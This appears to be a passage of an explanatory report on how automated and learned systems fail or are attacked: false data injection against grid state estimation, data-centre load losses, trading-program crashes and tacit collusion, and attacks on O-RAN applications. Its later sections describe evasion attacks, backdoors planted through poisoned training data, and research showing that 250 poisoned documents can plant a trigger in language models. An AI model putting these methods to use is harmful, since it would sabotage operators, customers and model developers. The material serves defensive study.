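Changing one meter makes the readings contradict each other, but an attacker who changes two meters to match can produce false readings that obey the laws of physics. If the line from B to A has a limit of 120 MW, these readings may lead the operator to pay a power plant to reduce its output unnecessarily. An attacker could also hide a real overload.

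The attacker needs access to enough meters, or to the links that carry their readings, and needs to know *H*, which means knowing the layout of the grid and the properties of its lines. Liu and colleagues proved that with *m* meters and *n* unknown angles, any *m* − *n* + 1 meters are always enough, which is two in the triangle. Fewer may be enough in a large grid, because changing the angle at one substation affects only the meters there, on its lines and at neighbouring substations. Kim, Tong and Thomas (2015) showed in *Subspace Methods for Data Attack on State Estimation* that an attacker who doesn't know *H* may be able to infer what is needed from recorded readings.

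The attack is harder in practice than in theory. Operators switch lines in and out, so an attack calculated for yesterday's layout may leave a visible residual today. The full equations for alternating current are also nonlinear, so an attack based on the simplified model fits them only approximately. Operators can also protect some of the meters. Bobba and colleagues (2010) showed that securing *n* meters is enough if their readings together determine the whole state. In the triangle, any two meters would do, because a false reading from the third would contradict them.

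In the best-known attack on a power grid, in Ukraine in December 2015, intruders cut power by taking remote control of circuit breakers and opening them. They did not need to inject false data. False data injection has been mainly a subject of research and simulation, so there is little evidence of how often it would succeed against a working control centre.

Learned detectors try to catch what the residual test misses. The residual test examines one set of readings at a time, while a detector can learn what usually happens at a given hour, or how demand at one substation tends to follow demand at another. In simulations by Ozay and colleagues (2016), learned detectors outperformed methods based on state estimation. But they have weaknesses of their own:

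- **Simulated attacks.** Researchers have few real attacks to train on, so they generate them. A detector may learn the habits of the generator and miss an attack that works differently.
- **Attackers who adapt.** Li, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *ConAML*, constructed false readings that obeyed the physical constraints and also misled the detector, which greatly reduced its performance. Attacks on learned classifiers in other networks work in a similar way.
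- **False alarms.** Real attacks are probably so rare that nearly all of a detector's alarms would be false, even if it is seldom wrong.
- **Genuine surprises.** A rare but real event can look like an attack because nothing similar is in the training data. If the operator then discards the readings, the detector has created a false picture by itself.

### Data centres that disconnect together

Virginia has had several such surprises. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning-protection device failed on a 230-kilovolt transmission line, and about 1,500 MW of data-centre demand disappeared from the grid. *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* explains the event in a review by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the continent's power grids. The review does not name the state, but NERC's chief engineer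 later placed the event in Northern Virginia, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*.

Many faults on power lines are brief, so automatic equipment disconnects a faulty line and then tries to reconnect it. The grid's protection worked correctly every time, but this fault was permanent, so each attempt to reconnect the line caused another dip in voltage. Voltage in the area dipped six times in 82 seconds, falling to between 25% and 40% of normal for less than a tenth of a second each time.

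Data centres have batteries or flywheels that supply power during a voltage dip. Many sites return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers, but some also count the dips. These sites typically switch to their own generators after three dips within a minute and stay on them until somebody reconnects the site by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of load disconnected at that moment and stayed off for hours.

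Switching to backup is sensible for one data centre, because repeated dips may be the start of a longer power cut. It is less sensible when many large sites in the same area use similar settings, which led to a common-cause failure here. Robotaxis that stop when they are uncertain have the same problem.

Both mechanisms worked as their owners intended, but their combination caused the loss. Either side could probably have avoided most of it with a different setting. According to NERC's timings, no 60-second period contained more than four dips, so a threshold of five would never have been reached. If the utility's equipment had waited more than a minute before each new round of attempts to reconnect the line, the count would not have gone above two.

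The grid coped easily in 2024. Frequency rose to 60.047 hertz and returned to normal in about four minutes. Operators disconnected some equipment that supports voltage because the voltage had become too high. A similar loss followed on 17 February 2025, which the American Public Power Association puts at about 1,500 MW and Energy Connects at 1,800 MW.

A much larger loss of data-centre demand occurred on 22 July 2026. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives the preliminary findings of PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, and of Dominion, the utility in Virginia. A cable pulled loose on a 230-kilovolt line, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let a joint overheat. Within half a minute, 2,970 MW of data-centre demand had switched to backup power. This raised the voltage, which caused about 1,100 MW more to leave the grid a minute later. The 2024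 review describes no second wave. The first loss followed four faults in about 20 seconds, which would fit a counting scheme, although the preliminary findings do not confirm one.

PJM's total demand fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW in about a minute, less than the time between two steps of an L2RPN simulation. The drop was equivalent to a forecast error of nearly 4%, in the opposite direction from the shortage in the earlier illustration. In this case the operator needs plants that can quickly produce less, so a reserve of extra generation doesn't help. PJM was back within its limits in nine minutes, and the data centres returned within half an hour.

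NERC (2026) acknowledges that planners' studies had not predicted the losses in these events. No AI model made a mistake in any of them, and the findings do not show how much of the computing was for AI. The events are relevant to AI because demand for computing is adding many large sites of this kind to the grid. When NERC examined 33,282 MW of data-centre demand already in operation, planners' models could not predict how 77% of it would behave during a disturbance, according to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*.

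### The regulators' response

NERC's first steps were advisory. Its review of the 2024 event recommended that utilities get better models of large customers and account for those customers when setting equipment to reconnect lines. In September 2025 it sent utilities and grid operators a formal alert, and it concluded from their replies that most were not prepared.

In May 2026 NERC issued an alert at its highest level, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). The alert lists seven "essential actions", such as collecting each site's backup-power settings, installing fault recorders and agreeing on how to communicate in an emergency. Recipients had to acknowledge the alert and report back, but they face no penalty for ignoring the actions. In one action, NERC tells utilities to prevent data centres from losing supply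 during ordinary faults, but this excludes reductions in demand that customers initiate themselves, which is how NERC describes the 2024 event. For those, NERC asks planners to study the consequences and utilities to work with customers where possible.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) can make NERC's standards binding in the United States. On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest loss, it ordered NERC to file standards for these sites, and rules for registering their owners, by the end of the year. A plan for further standards is due by 1 March 2027, according to National Law Review's *FERC Directs NERC To File Reliability Standards That Apply To Data Centers* (2026). POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* notes that regulators had until then treated data centres mainly as ordinary customers. The order could allow regulators to hold them directly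 accountable.

The draft standards passed their final industry ballot by October. They would apply to sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). In May, NERC was considering registration thresholds of 20 MW and 60 kilovolts. The higher thresholds spare smaller companies the paperwork, but thirty 49 MW sites, together about as large as the 2024 loss, would not be covered.

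This first set of standards covers connection requirements and data for models. It does not specify how deep a dip a data centre must ride through (stay connected during). Wharton expected NERC to add that requirement in 2027.

Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM sent FERC separate proposals in November. PJM's proposal would require sites of 50 MW or more to ride through specified disturbances in voltage and frequency. PJM (2026) says such rules would have reduced the effects of the July event if data centres had followed them. That is plausible because the fault itself was routine, but PJM is arguing for its own proposal.

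The Data Center Coalition, the data-centre companies' trade group, told SAN that NERC's guidance should reflect the technical limits of the equipment and not single out one industry. Staying connected transfers some risk to the data centre, because a site that rides through three dips may face a fourth with its batteries partly drained. The amount of risk depends on the batteries and how fast they recharge, which the owners know better than the grid operator does.

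PJM wants its rules to take effect on 16 January 2027 and would give existing sites at least a year to comply. Even if FERC agrees, much of the roughly 10,000 MW of large computing sites already on PJM's grid could keep its present settings until January 2028. PJM forecasts up to 30,000 MW more by 2030.

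## Financial markets: trading programs that fail together

In financial markets, many trading programs may stop buying at the same moment, much as data centres can disconnect from the grid together after a few voltage dips. Stopping protects each program's owner, but if most programs stop, anyone who has to sell can't find a buyer at a sensible price.

This happened in the United States on 6 May 2010, in what is now called the flash crash. The programs involved seem to have done what their owners wanted. Two years later, by contrast, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a defect in its own software. Both cases involved programs that followed fixed rules, so they provide a baseline for asking what learned components add.

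### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, a router called SMARS, took customers' "parent" orders, split them into smaller "child" orders and sent these to the exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, investigated what went wrong on 1 August 2012. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives this sequence:

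1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when it had filled a parent order. Nobody tested Power Peg again afterwards.
3. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a programme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to start. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once activated Power Peg. Knight meant to delete the old code.
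4. From 27 July Knight installed the new code in stages. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and no second person checked the work.
5. On 1 August orders with the flag arrived. Seven servers processed them correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer had its counter and kept sending child orders for parent orders it had already filled.

In 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

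Releasing the code in stages did not reveal the missed server, presumably because no live order carried the flag until the exchange's programme began. Starting at 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". These emails were a warning, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

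Staff then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which began to run Power Peg too. AT&T could safely go back to its older software in 1990, but Knight's older software contained the defect, and incoming orders still carried the flag that activated it. To undo the change safely, staff would also have had to stop the flagged orders.

The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit. If the whole $6.65 billion had built up there at an even pace, it would have passed the limit in less than a second. But Knight had not connected the limit to the router, so the orders continued. Senior staff could see the position growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not display the limits, gave no automatic warnings and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight knew how to build an automatic shutdown, since it had one for some strategies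 of one trading group.

### The flash crash

Investors were already nervous on 6 May 2010 because of economic news from Europe, and by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers. *Crash Cart*, by a member of the futures market regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), describes how an institutional investor then used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth over $4 billion (Chilton, 2010). E-minis are futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 share index, so selling them protects an investor who owns shares against a fall in share prices.

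The program sold 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and finished within 20 minutes, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. Such a rule relies on high volume meaning that there are plenty of buyers, but volume also rises when other programs buy contracts and quickly resell them to each other.

A rough model shows the effect. Suppose other business amounts to 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells leads to *k* trades within that minute, counting the sale itself and any resales. Then

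this minute's volume = 10,000 + 0.09 × *k* × last minute's volume

| Trades per contract sold (*k*) | Volume per minute, once it settles | Time to sell 75,000 contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,000 | 76 minutes |
| 6 | 21,700 | 40 minutes |
| 10 | 100,000 | 16 minutes |

The number of lasting buyers is the same in every row. With *k* at 12 or more, volume would never settle, and the program would sell faster every minute until it had nothing left to sell. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how resales could speed up a program that its owner thought was adjusting to demand.

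Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, then spread the disruption to other venues. According to Finextra's *Flash in the pan?*, the official report also examined how key participants withdrew and liquidity (the ability to trade without moving the price much) disappeared. In extreme cases, trades can then take place at stub quotes, token prices that market makers post to meet their duty to always offer to buy and sell.

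Suppose ten market makers each offer to buy 1,000 shares at about $50. An order to sell 5,000 shares hardly moves the price. If eight of them withdraw, the first 2,000 shares of the same order sell at about $50 and the other 3,000 sell at the stub quote, which might be one cent.

At Knight, an engineer could have found the fault by testing a single server, because that server bought or sold more than the customer had ordered. Testing any one program would not have revealed what went wrong in the flash crash. The selling program worked as instructed, and it is prudent for a firm to stop trading in a violent market. Chilton writes that there was "no one culprit". The 9% rule is still open to criticism for ignoring the price, but it might have done little harm on a day with plenty of buyers.

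### Do firms use the same models?

The usual worry about AI in markets is that firms use similar models, data and providers, that similar models react alike, and that many traders reacting alike amplify price moves. If all three are true, AI could make something like the flash crash more likely even when every model works as intended.

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) cites a 2024 report by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, for the concern that widespread AI use could make firms' modelling more alike and markets more correlated. Their 2026 presentation of the same work cites the Bank of England's 2025 assessment for a related concern about market concentration.

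It is hard to measure how far these concerns have already come true. A record of trades can show who bought what and when, but not which model recommended it. Goldstein (2026), an economist at the Wharton School, told a European Central Bank forum that data limitations still hindered empirical research on AI trading.

The evidence that trading firms are adopting AI is stronger than the evidence that their systems are alike. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) note in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* that the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type based on reinforcement learning, and that leading hedge funds are adopting AI. In an earlier draft, they say that trading systems often rely on similar underlying models. But two funds that license the same language model can still give it different data, instructions and time horizons.

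If regulators knew each provider's market share, they could square each share and add the results to get the chance that two randomly chosen firms use the same provider. With shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the chance is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04, or 38%. With shares of 80%, 10% and 10%, it is 66%.

Firms that share a provider can also fail together even if their models make different trades. JPMorgan Chase's outage in November 2026 affected one bank's customers, but an outage at a company that supplies models or computing to many firms could remove all of their trading programs from the market at once. The effect on liquidity would resemble that of the 2010 withdrawals, even though the programs would not have stopped in response to market risk.

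### Do similar models react alike?

Hansen and Lee, two Federal Reserve economists, tested whether language models herd, that is, ignore their own information to follow other traders. They repeated a 2009 experiment in which Cipriani and Guarino had tested 32 financial professionals in London, in groups of eight, but used language models as the traders.

Each group traded an asset that would turn out to be worth either 0 or 100. Every trader received a private hint that was right 70% of the time, saw the price and the earlier trades, and chose to buy, sell or do nothing. In one version, everyone knew there was news about the asset, and the best choice was always to follow one's own hint. In the other, the market maker who set the price was unsure whether there was news and adjusted the price too slowly, so following the crowd could be profitable.

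The economists used four models: two versions of Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro.

| Share of decisions | Professionals | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| News certain: followed own hint | 46% | 61% |
| News certain: herded | about 5% | 0% |
| News uncertain: followed own hint | 51% | 97% |
| News uncertain: herded | about 6% | 0% |

Most of the remaining decisions were to stay out of the market on one or both hints, or to trade against the crowd. The models also differed more than the averages suggest. When news was certain, Llama 3 followed its hint 98% of the time, but Nova Pro and the older Claude followed theirs less than 40% of the time.

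The models avoided herding partly because most of them wrongly ignored what other traders had done. They valued the asset at 70 after a good hint and 30 after a bad one. In one round, the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale. Given that history, the asset was worth about 96 to a trader with a good hint and 83 to one with a bad hint, so buying was right either way. The newer Claude would have sold on the bad hint.

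When Hansen and Lee told the models which conditions made herding profitable, the models herded in 47% of decisions in the uncertain version of the experiment. Their expected winnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of play money. The share of decisions in which herding was profitable also rose, from 37% to 82%, probably because each trader who joined the crowd made the trend look stronger to the next. A firm that trades for profit has an obvious reason to give its models similar instructions.

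The experiment was not designed to test whether similar models make similar trades. Each trader received a separate hint, so two copies of one model often had hints that favored opposite trades. In a real market, a thousand copies might process the same news story and all sell. Economists call this spurious herding because the traders are not imitating each other. A model that never herds in Hansen and Lee's sense could still herd in this way.

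One of their side experiments bears more directly on the second premise. The economists changed the good hint from white to red and the bad hint from blue to green. The older Claude then got every decision wrong, buying on bad hints and selling on good ones. The newer Claude hardly changed, and Nova Pro remained mostly rational. Llama 3 did not reverse its trades but sometimes bought regardless of the hint. All the copies of one model therefore shared a mistake that the other models did not make. This supports the premise for identical models in an unfamiliar situation and suggests that using different models gives some protection. However, this is one artificial case, and the models' makers have since replaced them.

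### Do like reactions amplify price moves?

Suppose 100 traders each buy or sell one lot, with equal chances. If they decide independently, their purchases and sales mostly cancel, and the typical imbalance is 10 lots. If the correlation between any two traders is *r*, the typical imbalance is

√(100 + 100 × 99 × *r*)

This gives an imbalance of 33 lots at a correlation of 0.1 and 71 lots at 0.5. Since prices respond to the imbalance, a correlation of only 0.1 can more than triple the usual price move.

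*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) also argues that a market can produce good prices from individually naive traders, as long as their errors are independent and so cancel out. Traders that learn from similar data or run the same model may share errors, which don't cancel out.

But a shared reaction can be correct. If a bank is insolvent, its share price should fall quickly, and traders who all sell help it fall. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a discussion of Hansen and Lee's work, Liu points out that AI could increase or reduce herding, and that herding could increase or reduce stability. The third premise is most convincing when the shared reaction is wrong, or when too few traders are left to take the other side.

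### Programs that learn to hold back

Learning programs can also harm a market gradually, by competing less. Dou and colleagues simulated traders that privately know what an asset is worth. To illustrate what such traders stand to gain, suppose two of them know that a share is worth $12 more than its price, and every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by $1.

| | First trader buys | Second trader buys | Price rises by | First trader's profit | Second trader's profit |
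|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4,000 | 4,000 | $8 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Both hold back | 3,000 | 3,000 | $6 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| Only the second holds back | 4,500 | 3,000 | $7.50 | $20,250 | $13,500 |

Both earn more if both hold back, but each can earn still more by buying more while the other holds back. When both hold back, the price is also less informative, because it reflects only half of the $12 instead of two thirds.

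The simulated traders used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table with an estimated value, *Q*, for every possible order in every situation. After each trade it updates one entry:

new *Q* = 0.99 × old *Q* + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best *Q* in the next situation)

At first the programs mostly try random orders, and later they increasingly choose the order with the highest *Q*. The basic experiment had two programs, each choosing from 15 order sizes, and the economists ran it 1,000 times for each set of conditions. The programs could not communicate, and knew only the latest price, the asset's previous value and its current value. They still learned to trade less aggressively and earned more than they would have under competition.

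How the programs came to trade with restraint depended on the market. When there was little random trading by others and many investors ignored news, the price revealed whether someone had bought or sold aggressively. If someone had, all the programs traded aggressively for a while. This punishment, which nobody had programmed, reduced everyone's profits and made restraint worthwhile again.

In noisier markets the price revealed too little for that, but the programs still kept their orders small because of a bias in how they learned. A program that lost a lot of money on a large order through bad luck stopped placing large orders, so it never learned that they were profitable on average. Good luck did not have the opposite effect, because the program repeated the lucky order and soon learned its true value. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

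All the traders used the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues say this uniformity helps produce the result but isn't necessary. They also think firms would avoid better algorithms, because rivals would copy them and everyone's profits would shrink. This second claim is less convincing, since the first firm to upgrade could earn more until the others caught up.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling this collusion when there is no agreement. The objection matters legally because regulators look for communication or shared intent. It doesn't affect the finding that liquidity falls and prices become less informative, which makes a market less able to absorb a large sale.

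The time the programs needed is a better reason for doubt. They took from about 20 million to 50 billion rounds to settle, which at one round per millisecond is from most of a trading day to more than eight years of trading. A real market would usually change before the slower programs settled, although firms could train them in simulators first.

Other simulations have produced similar results. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) reports that Cont and Xiong found learning market makers settled on wider gaps between their buying and selling prices than competition would produce. Goldstein presented newer work in which programs that plan ahead learned to jointly push prices up and then sell, creating a bubble and a crash-like reversal. This is the most direct evidence that learning could cause sudden disruptions, but it too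 comes from a simulated market.

### Halts, price limits and kill switches

A kill switch disconnects a program or a whole firm from the market. It can be a button or a limit that automatically blocks new orders. It is the natural remedy for a fault like Knight's. If Knight's loss had grown evenly, each minute would have cost about $10 million, so an automatic stop after one minute would have saved about $450 million.

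An SEC rule from 2010 already required brokers to block orders that exceeded preset capital limits or looked like errors or duplicates. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement case under that rule. Knight's staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, and kept looking for the fault while the orders continued.

Price limits reject trades outside a band around a recent price. With a 5% band around $50, nobody could trade below $47.50, so the sale at one cent could not happen. The seller would still have no buyer, but would have time to wait for one. Limits do less against a fault like Knight's, because a program can buy billions of dollars of shares in many companies without moving every price far.

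A trading halt stops everyone in a market from trading for a set time. On 6 May 2010 an automatic system at the Chicago exchange CME halted trading in E-minis. According to the official report reproduced in *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010), such a pause can give participants time to reassess their strategies and allow an orderly market to return. A halt therefore addresses the interaction between programs, at least when the problem is a temporary lack of buyers. But traders can move to venues that remain open, so related markets may have to stop together.

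Hansen and Lee think automatic trading halts (circuit breakers) can reduce irrational herding but do little when traders have a sound reason to follow each other, such as doubts about a bank's capital. Halts may also do little when identical models have all misread the same news. After a five-minute halt, the models would still have the same inputs and would probably produce the same output. The halt would help only if people, or different models, identified the mistake during it and then bought.

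Kill switches can make an interaction between trading programs worse. According to the official report, one participant's withdrawal may not matter much, but many withdrawing at once can cause a liquidity crisis. If every firm sets its model to stop trading in unfamiliar conditions, most buyers could leave the market in a single afternoon. A program could instead reduce the size of its orders gradually, but its owner would then bear more risk.

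None of these tools would detect programs that have learned to compete less. Prices would move normally and no limit would trigger.

### Whether officials have blamed machine learning

The SEC attributed Knight's losses to old code and poor controls, and the official account of the flash crash centres on a selling program with a fixed rule. Neither explanation includes machine learning as a cause. In their 2026 presentations, neither Goldstein nor Hansen and Lee cite any later disruption that a regulator has attributed to machine learning. Hansen and Lee say that generative AI is at an early stage of adoption and that its large-scale effects on markets have yet to appear.

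Such a finding would also be hard to make. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) dates the final report on the flash crash to 30 September 2010, almost five months after the crash, even though the main selling program followed a rule that fits in one sentence. With learned programs, investigators would have to rerun several firms' models on the day's data, first separately and then together, to see whether the disruption came from one model or from their interaction. No firm could do this alone, because it doesn't have its competitors' models. A regulator could, but only if the firms had kept the exact versions they were using.

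## Attacks on AI in mobile networks

In the newest kind of mobile network, programs from several firms all run on controllers that the operator owns, so the operator is better placed to study how they interact than a financial regulator is with the programs of the firms it oversees. An attacker who gains access to those controllers can mislead the programs. Researchers have done this in laboratories by altering the measurements a program reads, corrupting its training data, and hiding instructions in text that an AI agent reads. Most breaches at real operators have come from more ordinary weaknesses.

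### How an open radio access network works

The radio access network is the part of a mobile network that connects phones to the operator's other equipment by radio. A single vendor traditionally supplied its hardware and software as one package. In an open radio access network (O-RAN), standard interfaces let the operator combine parts from several vendors, including the applications that manage the network. Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, describe how it works:

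1. Base stations report measurements, such as signal strength, error rates and how much of each cell's capacity is in use. (A cell is the area that one transmitter serves.)
2. A controller makes the measurements available to applications, usually through a shared database.
3. The applications choose actions, such as lowering a cell's power. Some follow fixed rules and others are learned components.
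4. The controller sends these actions to the base stations, which carry them out.

An O-RAN network has two such controllers. The faster one completes these steps in 10 milliseconds to one second, too quickly for a person to approve each decision. The slower one takes more than a second, and often minutes or hours.

*Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) describes four common applications. One adjusts handovers of phones between cells so that fewer connections drop. Another shifts phones from busy cells to quieter ones. A third tunes transmit power, and a fourth saves energy by switching off cells with few users.

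### When two working applications conflict

These applications can conflict even when each one works correctly. An energy-saving application may lower a cell's power while a coverage application raises it to give phones a stronger signal. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues, 2026) calls this a direct conflict because both applications change the same setting.

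Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN*, created such a conflict with real radio equipment, one base station and three phones. Two rule-based applications divided the cell's capacity between a priority group and an ordinary group of customers, and recalculated the split every ten seconds. One application always split the capacity equally. The other gave the priority group a share of

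(priority group's fraction of all phones + 1/2) / 2

| Phones connected | Priority share, first application | Priority share, second application |
|---|---|---|
| One in each group | 50% | 50% |
| Two priority, one ordinary | 50% | 58% |

The two applications' settings did not conflict until the third phone connected, after which each application kept overwriting the other's setting. In one run, the ordinary customer's download speed swung between about 10 and 24 megabits per second. The two settings alone would have moved that customer's share only between 42% and 50%, so the switching seems to have disturbed the traffic in other ways too.

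In ten further runs, the controller always rejected the equal-split application's requests when they conflicted with the other application's. The typical variation in speed fell by 78%, from 2.96 to 0.65 megabits per second. Average speed rose slightly, but this may be due to chance because the runs varied so much. The drawback of the rule was that the network no longer aimed for an equal split whenever the requests conflicted.

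Such a rule works only if the controller can detect that two applications are changing the same setting. It would miss an indirect conflict, in which one application reduces a cell's power while another steers more phones towards that cell.

Almohammedi and colleagues propose blending the two requests rather than always favouring the same one. A simulated copy of the network predicts which blend will work best, and the controller compares the predictions with what happens on the live network. If they no longer match, the controller returns to the blend that has worked best on the live network so far. In simulations where the copy had become badly inaccurate, this cut the shortfall from the ideal result by about 95%, compared with continuing to follow the copy's predictions.

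An operator who logs actions can recognise a direct conflict because the log shows two applications requesting different values for the same setting. An attack can degrade service just as badly without producing conflicting requests.

### Altered inputs that mislead a classifier

An attacker can make a learned application decide wrongly by slightly changing its inputs. These changes work because they all push the decision in the same direction, whereas random errors mostly cancel out.

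Suppose a classifier multiplies 100 measurements by weights of either 0.1 or −0.1, adds up the products, and reports interference if the total is above zero. If every measurement is off by 0.1 in a random direction, the total typically changes by about 0.1. If an attacker chooses the directions to match the signs of the weights, errors of the same size change the total by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

Gajjar and colleagues tested this kind of attack on a working O-RAN testbed. They assumed that the attacker had already installed a malicious application on the controller. O-RAN requires certificates and signed software packages, but a signature only identifies an application's supplier and doesn't guarantee how the application will behave later. The malicious application also needs permission to read the measurements and the victim's decisions, and to write to the data that the victim uses. An operator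 might grant this write access by mistake, and some applications need it because they prepare data for others.

The attacker can work out how to mislead the victim's model by training a copy on its inputs and decisions and looking for input changes that mislead the copy. This doesn't require seeing inside the model or flipping bits in its memory. *Rogue Cell* (2025) describes how an attacker without an application on the controller can use an untrusted cell to mislead the application that steers phones between cells.

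The main target in the testbed was a classifier that uses spectrograms, pictures of signal strength by frequency and time, to detect jamming of the network. The best copy of the classifier gave the same answer as the original 99.6% of the time. The table gives the classifier's accuracy under two versions of the attack, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Size limit on the changes | Changes tailored to each picture | One pattern for all pictures |
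|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 87% | 99% |
| 0.2 | 66% | 89% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 37% |

Tailored changes do more damage at the same limit, but each took about four seconds to calculate with this copy. That was too slow for the fast controller, and the attack would have missed 87.5% of the pictures. A pattern prepared in advance can be added to every picture immediately.

When the researchers turned on a jammer and altered the pictures with the prepared pattern, the classifier failed to report the interference reliably. The network therefore did not switch to a more robust way of transmitting, so errors rose and speeds fell. In this test, the harm depended on both the jammer and the altered pictures. An operator would see the application running normally and customers getting poor service, and could easily blame bad radio conditions.

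The second target was a slower application that saves power by switching cells off. Gajjar and colleagues trained it on 40 days of data from a city's mobile network and tested the attack's effects in a network emulator. The largest changes caused a wrong decision 90% of the time and the wrong decision the attacker wanted 69% of the time. For the smallest changes, these rates were 7% and 1%. In the emulator, the attack switched off two of six extra-capacity cells at a busy time. Their users moved to a cell that was already serving others, and download speeds dropped sharply.

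The most damaging changes are also the largest, so they should be the easiest to detect. Gajjar and colleagues leave it to future work to measure how noticeable they would be.

They also tested two defences. The better one was adversarial training, which adds altered examples, labelled with the correct answers, to the training data. The attacker then needed changes nearly twice as large, but the attack still succeeded. This defence adds no delay to the application's decisions, although the training set grew from 1,500 to 12,000 examples. The test somewhat favoured the defender, because the altered examples came from the same copy that the attacker used. A real operator wouldn't know which copy an attacker had trained.

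Restricting write access may be a better first step, because it would stop a malicious application from altering the data, however vulnerable the victim's model is. It doesn't reduce accuracy, but it can't be used on applications that need to write to the database. For those, Gajjar and colleagues suggest monitoring both the data and the applications' behaviour after installation.

### Corrupted training data

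An attacker can also interfere while a model is being trained. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (2026), a survey of O-RAN data, distinguishes evasion, which changes a finished model's inputs, from poisoning, which changes the data a model learns from. Poisoning can make a model perform worse overall or plant a backdoor, a harmful response that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

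In *ORAN-DEFEND*, Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors in applications that control the network. They argue that operators will increasingly buy such applications already trained, because training them is expensive. An attacker would have to corrupt the training data and later get the trigger that activates the backdoor into the live measurements. Until the trigger appears, the application behaves normally, so an ordinary acceptance test would not reveal the backdoor.

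The experiment used recordings from a network emulator. Each input contained eight measurements, such as speed and signal strength, at 20 successive moments. The application could only maintain the quality of service or degrade it. The researchers planted the backdoor in four ways. When they used a trigger that resembled ordinary measurements, three of the four resulting applications chose the harmful action every time.

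The application's performance score fell from about 0.2 to between −3.8 and −4.8 in most tests. This fall is a poor measure of harm to customers, because most of it came from a penalty the researchers had attached to the harmful choice. Without the penalty, the score under attack was −0.16. The recordings also could not respond to the application's decisions, so the experiment measured those decisions but not their effect on a network.

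Their defence works without opening or retraining the application. It learns from a small amount of trusted data how the measurements normally vary together, and removes anything that doesn't fit before the application sees it. Suppose two measurements are always equal in normal operation:

| | Measurements | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Trigger that breaks the pattern | 6, 4 | 5, 5 |
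| Trigger that follows the pattern | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

The filter takes the nearest pair of equal numbers, which removes the first trigger completely and leaves the second untouched. Similarly, in the results, the filter restored normal behaviour in all four applications when the trigger lay outside the usual patterns. When the trigger resembled ordinary measurements, the filter fully restored one application but recovered at most 22% of the lost score in the other three. False data injection in power grids exploits the same weakness, because false readings pass the test if they are consistent with each other.

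A neural network trained to reconstruct normal measurements recovered at least 94% of the lost score in all four cases, but it needs a separate training phase. Both defences need clean data to learn from. When 10% of the filter's data was contaminated, recovery for one of the attacks fell from 99.9% to zero.

Language models learn from far more data than these applications do, much of it from public websites. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of documents an attacker has to poison stays nearly constant as the training set grows. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

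Adding 250 malicious documents to the training text was enough to poison models of every size tested, but 100 were too few. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1%, which for these models would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

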